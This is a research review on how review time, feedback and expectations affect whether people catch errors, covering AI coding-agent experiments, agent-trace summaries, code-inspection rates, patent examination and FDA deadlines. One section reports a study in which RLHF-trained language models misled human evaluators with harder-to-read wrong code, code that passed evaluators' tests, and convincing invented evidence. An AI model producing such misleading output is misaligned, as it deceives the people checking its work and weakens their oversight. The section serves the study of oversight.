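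The effect may also depend on what reviewers learn about their past decisions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people received feedback after every answer, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. When people matched unfamiliar faces, the effect appeared only with feedback. When people sort ambiguous items into categories without feedback, they can do the opposite and start to include milder cases in a category as it becomes rarer. Reviewers of AI output often learn of a missed error months later, if at all. They may therefore miss fewer clear errors than the laboratory figures suggest, but object to ever smaller faults on matters of judgement, such as code style or tone.

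For AI output, the ranking of errors by how hard they are to find is a safer guide than any of the percentages, because a reviewer needs the same information to find a mistake whether a person or an AI system made it. A reader can spot a misspelling from the word alone, but needs the sentence to spot a wrong word and the spreadsheet's purpose to spot a wrong formula. Schroter and colleagues warn that journal reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors to do with the context of a study, which may require knowledge from outside the manuscript to find.

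The percentages, by contrast, depend on who the reviewers were, how many errors the researchers planted and of what kinds, and whether the reviewers expected to find any. Language models seldom misspell words, so a larger share of their mistakes will be the kinds people find hardest to catch. If the shop used Panko's 63% for its refund code, it would be assuming that a programmer notices a breach of a tax rule as readily as a student notices a planted error in a spreadsheet.

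## Planted-error experiments with AI output

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is the closest to the online shop's situation. They asked 36 people to each produce six short Python functions with a coding agent, for jobs a gym might need, such as billing members or building a waiting list. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and failed the automatic checks in the other two, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

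Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
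| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
| Class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |

The billing task, which resembles the shop's refund change, was the easiest. A charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, so anyone who tried that example could see the error. The scheduling defect was a wrong comparison sign, and a test would expose it only if one class began exactly when another ended. The 39% is an average over these six defects, and six others could easily have given a very different figure.

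Most of the 43 failures happened even though people did some checking. In six, participants relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they did further checks that didn't target a particular risk, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Extra time would have done little for someone who kept rerunning an example with no refund in it. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but misread it. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it, so the detection rate was about 45% rather than 39%.

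Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Allowing extra review time only when reviewers felt unsure would have missed most of these errors.

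A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. It is plausible that one good result is enough to relax a reviewer, but this evidence is thin. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall, participants resolved about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already met a visible failure in that round.

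Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They went beyond the required checks about as often in both halves (about 92% of the time in the first and 91% in the second), but in the second half they more often recognised the defect when they checked. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

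### Whether longer reviews caused the detection

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. The 10.8 minutes include the time people spent repairing the code and testing the repair after they found the defect, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have led to many more fixes. If everyone had searched for 5.8 minutes and repairs had taken five, the study would have produced these same averages, and searching for longer might have found nothing more.

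Suspicion could also cause the gap, because someone who expects a hidden defect is likely to spend longer looking and to choose better tests. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other. They rated themselves as more thorough on the task they resolved, by 0.93 points on a five-point scale. Because this compares each person with themselves, it rules out fixed differences between people, such as skill. But participants gave the ratings afterwards, and fixing a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

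The differences between tasks don't suggest that time alone was enough. People spent longer on the class schedule than on billing and did far worse. Across the six tasks, the correlation between average time and the share resolved is −0.37, which is too weak to mean much with six points. But harder tasks may take longer and so hide a real benefit of time, as in records of everyday review.

Removing the repair stage helps only partly. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, participants judged whether content was true and whether AI had made it, and had nothing to fix afterwards. Judgements that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right about truth 74% of the time, compared with 67% for faster ones. The figures were 56% and 48% for whether AI had made the content. But participants still chose their own pace, so the slower judgements may have come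 from more careful people or concerned different items.

To settle the question, experimenters would have to assign time limits at random. They might give reviewers 5, 10 or 20 minutes to examine the same AI-written change, ask them to flag an error as soon as they find it, and leave repairs for a separate session. Some of the changes should be correct, so that the experimenters can also measure false alarms. The analysis should compare reviewers by assigned limit rather than by minutes used, because those who stop early have again chosen their own time. Two limits are just enough to estimate the ceiling a and the speed λ of the detection curve, and a third would let the experimenters test the curve's shape.

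Such an experiment needs only about 100 independent reviews under each time limit to have the conventional 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between detection rates of 40% and 60%. It would need more if each person did several reviews, because results from the same person would be related.

### Checking an agent's record of its steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

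In the opening study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Many participants found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

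The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the trace of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations linking each statement to screenshots, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the last study, they built the specification into a new interface and compared that interface with the original trace. People had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

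| Interface | Wrong answers caught | Average time on a wrong answer | Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 min | not reported |
| Citation | 52% | 4.9 min | not reported |
| Specification | 65% | 9.0 min | not reported |
| Original trace (last study) | 54% | 4.4 min | 3.6 |
| New interface (last study) | 54% | 3.9 min | 4.8 |

The specification did best among the three summaries and also took longest. Each format had its own tasks, and the times include thinking aloud, so the specification's advantage could come from the format, the extra time or easier questions. The last study balanced the tasks between the two interfaces. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful difference. Their published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface,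 and that the whole improvement came from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected when using the original trace. With the new interface, participants spent about half a minute less per wrong answer. They were also more confident when they missed an error, perhaps because the green check marks next to the requirements reassured them.

Repairs may account for much of the large time gap between successful and unsuccessful reviews in the coding experiment. The gap almost disappeared in the last study, where participants only had to judge an answer and the researchers stopped timing once they had done so. With the original trace, people who caught an error took an average of 271 seconds and people who missed one took 252. With the new interface, the averages were 230 and 234. The five-minute limit probably reduced these differences, though, and checking a web search is different from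 checking code.

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. A list of steps can look sensible even when one of them went wrong, and it omits any source the agent never opened. Several participants asked to see what the agent had failed to find, or which other routes it could have taken.

Doctors who check AI-drafted notes face the same difficulty with omissions. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, says omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the clinician has to notice that something is absent. It also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so checking can work very well for some kinds of error. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI draft, but that figure has no matching detection rate.

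*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from the draft with the invented treatment, five removed it and the least experienced left it in. The omissions seem to have been minor, since the physicians left out the same items in 21 of the 36 corresponding notes they wrote by hand. One invention is far too few to estimate a detection rate, but it was a real AI error rather than a planted one.

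### When errors become more convincing

Reviewers can also catch fewer errors in the same amount of time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an AI system's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people are likely to approve. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF, with automatic stand-ins for human approval as the training reward.

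The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their wrong output. People approved 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30% before the training. For wrong answers about passages, approval rose from 41% to 65% under one version of the training and from 47% to 70% under another. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its wrong arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Models that the researchers rewarded for being correct misled people far less.

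Evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the training, and their average time on a program rose slightly, from 540 seconds to 558. Detection for programs still fell from 70% to 52%. Under the exponential curve with no detection ceiling, that means λ dropped by about two-fifths, and evaluators would have needed about 15 minutes to reach the detection rate they had previously reached in nine. If the training instead lowered their detection ceiling, no amount of extra time would have made up the difference. Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their results can't show which happened. Their models were also small and are now long out of date, so the size of the effect may not apply to current systems.

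More recent experiments have also kept the time limit fixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gave participants three minutes to judge each AI answer to a maths question, and *HoT* (2025) gave them two minutes to judge a piece of AI reasoning. *HoT* recorded a judgement of "incorrect" whenever a participant ran out of time. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what to accept, but it can make a tight limit look better than it is, because a person who hasn't found the error by the deadline still gets credit for rejecting the answer.

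### Changing the time limit or the reviewer's expectations

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied the time limit in *Stuck on Suggestions*. In their study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, and the researchers randomised whether the timed or untimed images came first.

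Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI estimate, the averages were 11.7 and 12.2. The countdown therefore added little error, and the evidence that it added any is weak. The difference for experts working alone is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that a time limit can only do harm. An analysis of all the conditions together found no significant effect of the countdown.

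The countdown had a clearer effect on the experts' reliance on the AI system, which rose from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Rosbach and colleagues also looked at a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a sample must reach for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 assessments, an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold without AI followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. In 29, an expert who had been on the wrong side moved to the right one after seeing a correct AI estimate.

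The harmful switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 each, but the experts' final estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The number of cases is small, and pathologists normally estimate percentages at a glance, so a ten-second limit restricts them much less than it would restrict someone reviewing a 200-line program. For other kinds of review, the shift towards the AI system's answer is more worrying, because a reviewer who relies more on the output as time runs short contributes less independent judgement when nobody has time to look again.

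Experience offered some protection, since experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI estimate. Advanced programmers also did better in the coding experiment, and the physician who missed the invented splint was junior. These results are consistent, although none of the studies assigned experience at random.

Experimenters can also leave the review time open and vary how many errors reviewers expect. Lijo did this with an AI model, which checked AI-drafted briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When he told the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though it tended to check either everything or nothing. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

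Because Lijo set the reviewer's expectations himself, it is clear that lower expectations caused the reviewer to check less and therefore miss more errors. People may respond differently, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with them.

Lijo also calculates how much time is lost when a reviewer misjudges the error rate tenfold, assuming the reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and otherwise chooses the best review time. If the reviewer underestimates the rate but still finds it high enough to justify checking, they save about 12 minutes of review per task, but others spend so much time dealing with the extra errors that the net loss is 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. A team that doesn't know how often its AI system is wrong would therefore do better to guess too high than too low.

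## Review speed and defects found in code inspection

Software engineers have recommended speeds for code review since the 1970s, and a common upper limit is 200 lines an hour. At that rate, reviewing the 200-line refund change should take an hour rather than ten minutes. The evidence for this limit comes from scheduling experience, company records and course exercises, none of which involved planted errors or randomly assigned review times.

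### Fagan's inspections at IBM

The practice of setting review speeds in lines per hour goes back to IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal inspection there by a team of about four people. Each person first studies the code alone. The team then meets, and a reader paraphrases every piece of the program's logic while the others look for errors. The programmer then repairs the errors, and a moderator checks the repairs.

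Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for the private study and 150 for the meeting. These were conservative starting figures for scheduling work on systems software, and he expected teams to replace them as they built up their own records. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) likewise told each site to adapt the time estimates to its own circumstances. At Fagan's rates, each of four people would need 96 minutes to study the refund change and 80 minutes to discuss it, for a total of nearly 12 person-hours.

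Fagan also described a much faster inspection at Aetna, an insurance company. Its programmers studied a 4,439-line program at 709 lines an hour, then went through it in meetings at 539 lines an hour. Inspections of the design and code together found 38 errors per thousand lines. Testing found another eight per thousand, and six months of use found none, so the inspections caught 82% of all the errors found. By comparison, inspections in one systems project found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

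Aetna's program was probably easier to check than an operating system, which may explain why its inspection was faster and also found more errors. The comparison therefore doesn't show that faster inspection finds more errors, but it is a good reason to distrust any single inspection rate for all code.

The limit of 200 lines an hour appears in a later version of the rules. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) gives the preparation rate as about 100 lines an hour and no more than 200. So the limit applied to preparation, the private study that in Fagan's scheme was mainly for understanding the code before the meeting. Counting both preparation and the meeting, each of Fagan's inspectors covered about 68 lines an hour. A lone reviewer who works at 200 lines an hour without a meeting gives the code less than a tenth of the labour Fagan's team would have.

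### The Cisco study and its main chart

Many programmers know a different set of limits, from a study completed at Cisco in 2006 by Smart Bear, which sold the review tool Cisco used. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, the study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code by 50 developers over ten months. Colleagues reviewed every change before it entered the shared code, and the tool recorded the lines, hours and defects.

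The study advised reviewing 200 lines of code at a time, and never more than 400, at under about 500 lines an hour and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. The time limit follows partly from the limits on size and speed, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take an hour. The average review in the study covered 1,280 lines, over three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large changes could account for much of that.

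The evidence for the speed limit is a chart of defects found per thousand lines against lines reviewed per hour. Defects per line fall as speed rises, and the study takes this to mean that fast reviewers miss more. But both measures depend on the number of lines. If two changes have the same number of defects and take the same time to review, the longer one has fewer defects per line and a higher review speed. The chart can therefore slope downwards even if every reviewer finds every defect.

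Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines of new logic containing three errors, and a reviewer finds all three in half an hour. Now suppose the change also renames a variable on hundreds of other lines, which the reviewer can check at a glance.

| Change | Errors found | Review time | Lines per hour | Errors found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines of new logic | 3 of 3 | 30 min | 200 | 30 |
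| The same, plus 100 renamed lines | 3 of 3 | 30 min | 400 | 15 |
| The same, plus 400 renamed lines | 3 of 3 | 30 min | 1,000 | 6 |
| The same, plus 900 renamed lines | 3 of 3 | 30 min | 2,000 | 3 |

On the Cisco chart, the last review would look ten times worse than the first, though the detection rate is 100% in every row.

A second weakness of the chart is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The article's own estimate is at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. If developers reviewed mature code faster, defects found per line would fall as speed rose for that reason alone.

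Smart Bear saw this problem in another of its results. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer, and reviewers found barely any defects in that code. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had made the reviewers less alert. The researchers read 300 of these reviews and decided the first explanation fitted better. The article describes no such check for the fast reviews.

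The advice could still be right. A speed of 1,000 lines an hour allows 3.6 seconds per line, which seems too little time for anyone to check difficult logic. But the chart can't show at what speed between 200 and 1,000 lines an hour reviewers start to miss more defects, or how many more they miss.

In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) criticised an earlier study for using code size on both sides of its equation. To avoid this, they treated preparation effort and size as separate influences on the number of defects found. They examined 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at a Lucent telecommunications site in Germany, and found that effort had more influence than size.

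They also found diminishing returns, using curves of the form F = αE^β, where F is the number of defects found, E is the effort and β lies between 0 and 1. If β were 0.5, doubling the effort would find 41% more defects. However, their measure of effort combined all the reviewers' hours, so part of the benefit may have come from having more people. They also counted only the defects reviewers found, and acknowledge that a low count can mean either that the review was poor or that the work reviewed was good.

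### Using later testing to count what reviewers missed

Aetna's 82% avoids the worst of these problems, because it compares what the inspections found with what turned up later. The same calculation works for any review:

share found = R / (R + L),

where R is the number of defects found in review and L the number found afterwards, by a compiler, by tests or by users. Suppose two reviews each find two defects. If testing then finds none in the first program and six in the second, the shares are 100% and 25%. The Cisco chart would treat the reviews as equally good if the programs were the same length. Line count also drops out of the share found, so it can no longer produce a falling curve by itself.

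The share is still too high whenever later testing misses a defect. If six more defects in the second program were never found, the reviewer caught 14% of the total. Silent defects are the hardest to account for, because they are counted only if someone notices them later.

*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) combined records of several hundred inspections at Bell Labs with results from later testing. It related effort per thousand lines of code to effectiveness, and used the relationship to recommend preparation effort and inspection speed.

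The most careful study of the limit of 200 lines an hour is Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). They used two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process (PSP), a course in which software professionals typically write ten programs and log their own time and defects. Review speed significantly influenced the share of defects removed, even after they allowed for developer ability and other features of how people worked. At 200 lines an hour or slower, reviewers found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews.

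*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) analysed later data from the course and got similar figures the other way round. Code reviews found 62% of the defects introduced during coding, and design reviews found 53% of those introduced during design. In both studies, programmers who followed the course's methods still missed a large share of the defects.

Paulk's earlier dissertation used PSP data to model how many defects per thousand lines of code survived into testing. Fewer survived when programmers spent more hours reviewing each thousand lines, after allowing for program size and the time spent on design and coding. Line count again enters both measures, but here it divides both, which would tend to make them rise together. It therefore can't explain why defect density fell as review time per line rose.

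The effect was not very stable, though. In his simpler models, each extra hour of code review per thousand lines was associated with 1.5 fewer surviving defects in C programs, compared with an average of 32. For C++ programs, the same kind of model showed no clear effect.

### How far the course results apply

PSP students review their own code, so they need little or no time to learn what each line is for. They also review it before compiling, when it still contains mistakes that a machine could find. An AI system's change has usually compiled and passed its tests before a person sees it, so the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot. Both differences suggest that a reviewer of unfamiliar, AI-written code would need to go slower than 200 lines an hour to match the students' results.

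The students also chose their own speed, and most exceeded the recommended limit. Those who kept to it may have been more careful in ways that a measure of ability doesn't capture. The course introduces reviews only at the seventh of the ten programs, so many students were still working out their best pace. Averages also don't show how much reviews varied. In one of Paulk's data sets, reviews clustered at the extremes, with many finding none of the defects and many finding all of them.

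Finding defects can also lengthen a review, as in the experiment with gym software. A student who would otherwise read 100 lines in 20 minutes, or 300 lines an hour, averages only 171 lines an hour if they find five defects and spend three minutes noting and fixing each.

### Who reviews the code, and how

One of the few inspection experiments to use random assignment on a real product also took place at Lucent. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections over 18 months while a team wrote a compiler for telephone-switching software. They randomly varied the number of reviewers (one, two or four), the number of inspection teams (one or two), and, when there were two teams, whether the author fixed the defects the first team found before the second team began.

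Single reviewers did worse than pairs, but four reviewers found no more defects per line than two. Splitting four people into two teams didn't help either. Porter and colleagues couldn't know how many defects the code contained, but random assignment should have spread faulty and clean code across the groups, so defects per line is a fairer measure here than at Cisco. Only 26 inspections used a single pair and only 13 used a team of four, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

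The experiment is better evidence against adding people than against adding time. It put no limit on preparation time, and the organisation usually covered at most 300 lines in up to two hours, or about 150 lines an hour, so these reviewers were probably not rushing. The result is compatible with reviewers missing many defects at 1,000 lines an hour.

A second paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), tried to explain why the results varied so much. The size of the code, its function in the compiler and the presence of two particular reviewers accounted for about half of the variation in defects found. *What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) reports that how the team organised the inspection accounted for only 3%.

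About half of the variation therefore remained unexplained. Some of it may reflect review time, which the researchers deliberately left out of the model because finding defects lengthens a review. Preparation time had a correlation of 0.26 with the number of defects a reviewer found while preparing. Alone, it would account for about 7% of the variation, and part of that would arise because finding defects adds to preparation time. The length of a review alone would have been a poor guide to what the review found.

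Changing the review method helped more than changing the team structure. Porter and Votta describe an experiment in which 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, in teams of three, inspected software requirements. Some reviewers followed step-by-step procedures for finding a particular class of defect. They found more of those defects than reviewers who used a checklist or no set method, and just as many of the others. The checklist was no better than having no method. In another experiment, people who searched alone twice found more defects than people who searched alone and then held a meeting. If a company has only one hour for review, deciding what the reviewer should look for may help as much as adding a second hour.

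### What reviewers comment on

Few programmers now hold meetings like Fagan's. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* describes a different practice, in which experts comment on small changes in their own area, each in their own time. Most companies use pull requests in a similar way. Reviewers have aims besides catching errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) lists enforcing coding standards, mentoring junior programmers and spreading knowledge of the system.

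Two studies at Microsoft, by Bacchelli and Bird in 2013 and by Czerwonka and colleagues in 2015, found that review comments are seldom about defects and more often about how clear and maintainable the code is. The Lucent experiment found a similar pattern before pull requests existed. Only 18% of the issues recorded at its inspection meetings were errors that affected how the program worked or broke its design. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% needed no change.

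These percentages measure the share of review comments that concern errors, not the share of errors that reviewers find. A reviewer who writes nine comments about variable names and one about the only error in a change has found every error, though only 10% of the comments concern one. The percentages do show that neither the number of comments nor the length of a review measures the effort spent finding errors. For example, someone who spends an hour reviewing the refund change may spend most of it on naming.

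AI review tools may not increase the share of serious defects among the issues reviewers raise. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers with AI assistance raise more minor issues but find no more of the serious defects. They also point out that AI coding tools increase the amount of code awaiting review, which makes time spent on minor issues a bigger problem.

### Using 200 lines an hour today

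The old rates are still useful for spotting reviews that are almost certainly too fast. The shop's programmer reviews code at six times the upper limit in the inspection rules, and faster than the speed at which Smart Bear concluded that reviewers probably weren't looking at the code at all. At that speed, the invented detection rate of 60% in ten minutes looks too high.

A manager can also use 200 lines an hour as a first estimate of workload, as Fagan intended with his own figures. At that rate, the shop's 100 weekly changes would take 6,000 minutes to review, but the shop has only 1,000 minutes for review. The estimate is rough, but a sixfold gap is large enough to act on without refining it.

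The review rate doesn't show whether an hour is enough for the shop. Suppose the programmer slows down to 200 lines an hour and finds 55% of the errors, in line with Kemerer and Paulk's "more than half". The expected remaining loss is 0.20 × (1 − 0.55) × $5,000 = $450 per change, over four times what the shop was willing to accept. A detection rate at one speed also doesn't show whether a second hour would help.

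A rate of 200 lines per hour is also a poor target for individual changes. A reviewer could meet it by leaving a file open for an hour without reading it. The rate would require five hours for a 1,000-line change that only renames a variable, but it allows nine minutes for 30 dense lines of refund logic, which could need far more. If AI systems produce more repetitive code than people do, line counts will overstate the work in some changes.

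To replace 200 with a rate of its own, the shop would need to record the size and review time of each change, the errors reviewers found and those that surfaced later. Bell Labs did much the same with its inspections and test results in the 1980s. The shop could then see whether slower reviews of similar changes missed fewer errors. It would get firmer evidence by assigning review time limits at random.

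## What happened when review time was cut: patents, drug approvals and radiology

Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study of brain and spine imaging in which diagnostic errors were associated with longer reading times. Difficult scans probably take longer and cause more errors, so the finding is no reason for radiologists to hurry.

Ordinary records of review are often misleading in this way, but the problem shrinks when a rule or an experimenter changes the review time. The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for deciding on new drugs. In a small experiment, radiologists read scans at their normal speed and in half the time. None of the material came from AI, but in each case a trained person had to check for faults in something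 that might have none.

### Patent examiners after a promotion

A US patent examiner compares an application with the "prior art", meaning earlier patents and publications, and can reject it if the invention isn't new or would have been obvious to a specialist. The law presumes the application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejecting it must grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including the search, the written rejection and the exchange with the applicant's lawyer.

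The Patent Office sets the hours an examiner is expected to spend on an application by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. The last two columns of the table show how much the share of applications granted rose, in percentage points, compared with the same examiners at grade 7.

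| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate | Rise after allowing for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 13, with partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

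The rise from the bottom grade to the top ranges from 9 to 19 points, depending on the statistical model. The 9-point figure comes from a small group of examiners who were promoted from grade 7 to grade 14 during the study.

Before this work, Lemley and Sampat had looked at 10,000 applications from January 2001 and found that longer-serving examiners granted more patents. *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014), a Written Description blog post by a scholar who commented on the paper at a conference, lists three explanations that Lemley and Sampat's data could not separate: senior examiners might have lost touch with the latest science, come to sympathise with patent owners, or had less time. A fourth possibility is that strict examiners tend to quit, leaving the lenient ones behind.

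Following the same examiners through their careers deals with the fourth explanation, because each examiner is compared only with their younger self. To separate the effect of review time from that of experience, Frakes and Wasserman used the fact that promotions don't arrive on a fixed schedule, especially from grade 12 upwards. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each of these promotions and eventually fell again during the years spent at the same grade. After nine years at grade 14, it was about 7 points below its level on arrival. If examiners were losing expertise or growing more sympathetic to patent owners, their grant rates should instead rise gradually with the years. However, the examiners who stayed long at the middle grades were a minority who were promoted slowly, and they may not be typical.

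Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so senior examiners shouldn't be getting easier ones. One check supports this only for promotions beyond grade 12, because the share of applications from large organisations, which examiners can't influence, rose by about 4.5 percentage points between grades 7 and 12 and then stayed flat.

The later promotions have a different weakness, because the last two also let examiners sign off some or all of their decisions without a senior colleague's approval. By grade 13, examiners have had four-fifths of their total cut in hours, but less than half of the eventual 10.8-point rise in their grant rate. The rest of the rise comes as they gain signing authority, while their hours fall by only another 15%. Weaker supervision could explain this, but so could the detection curve, on which each lost hour reduces detection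 more when few hours remain.

The pattern of rejections favours lack of time over slacking as the explanation. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several sources and argue that a specialist would have combined them, which takes longer than any other ground for rejection. Obviousness rejections fell the most after promotions, while rejections for lack of usefulness or unsuitable subject matter, which need no search, did not fall. An examiner who was slacking would have less reason to cut back on obviousness rejections in particular. Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, they found 54% of a patent's cited sources, with the applicant supplying the rest, but the examiner's share was 4 percentage points lower at grade 14 than at grade 7.

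### Were the extra patents mistakes?

If new examiners reject too many sound inventions, some of the additional grants at higher grades could be corrections rather than errors. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time are right on average. They test the quality of the extra patents indirectly, by checking whether owners paid to keep them in force. Patents granted by grade 14 examiners were 22 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than those granted by grade 7 examiners, and 42 points less likely after eight.

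Their explanation can't fully account for the eight-year figure. Their results imply that examiners grant roughly 54% of applications at grade 7 and 73% at grade 14, the top grade, so about a quarter of grade 14's patents would not have been granted at grade 7's rate. Even if owners had renewed none of those, the renewal rate would have dropped by at most 26 points. Something else must have lowered it too, perhaps the examiners' length of service, which the renewal analysis doesn't separate from grade. Citations give less support, since later patents cited those from grade 14 about as often as those from grade 7, although citations did decline from a peak in the middle grades.

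Renewal also depends on whether an invention makes money, and a valid patent can be worthless. Written Description leaves open whether renewals and citations can identify good patents at all. The evidence is therefore strong that less review time led to more grants, but weaker on how many of those grants were wrong.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the hours a grade 7 examiner gets would lower the overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or 60,000 to 80,000 patents a year. Their later submission to the Patent Office, *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), puts the number at 40,000. These estimates don't show whether the extra hours would be worth the cost. Written Description argues that the best number of bad patents is above zero, because many patents never matter to anyone and courts can strike down some of those that do. This argument is the loss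 standard applied to patents. Frakes and Wasserman reply that their preliminary evidence favours spending more at the Patent Office over leaving the work to the courts.

The Patent Office had left its time allowances largely unchanged since 1976, apart from adding two hours to every application in 2010. Two extra hours is about a fifth more time for a grade 14 examiner of compound tools, but only about 4% more for a new examiner of artificial intelligence. The 2017 submission proposes moving some hours from junior to senior examiners, which would keep total hours the same, or phasing in the cut at each promotion over a year. It also recommends controlled experiments. Some reduction makes sense because promoted examiners have shown that they can work well and should need less time, but the evidence suggests that their hours fall faster than their speed improves.

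### Drug approvals before a deadline

Until 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. A law passed that year let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, on condition that it decided nine out of ten applications on time. It had six months for priority drugs and twelve, later ten, for others. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs and found that approvals began to bunch just before the deadline. For a priority drug still under review, the chance of approval was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped by a factor of nearly twelve. For other drugs, the bunching moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did.

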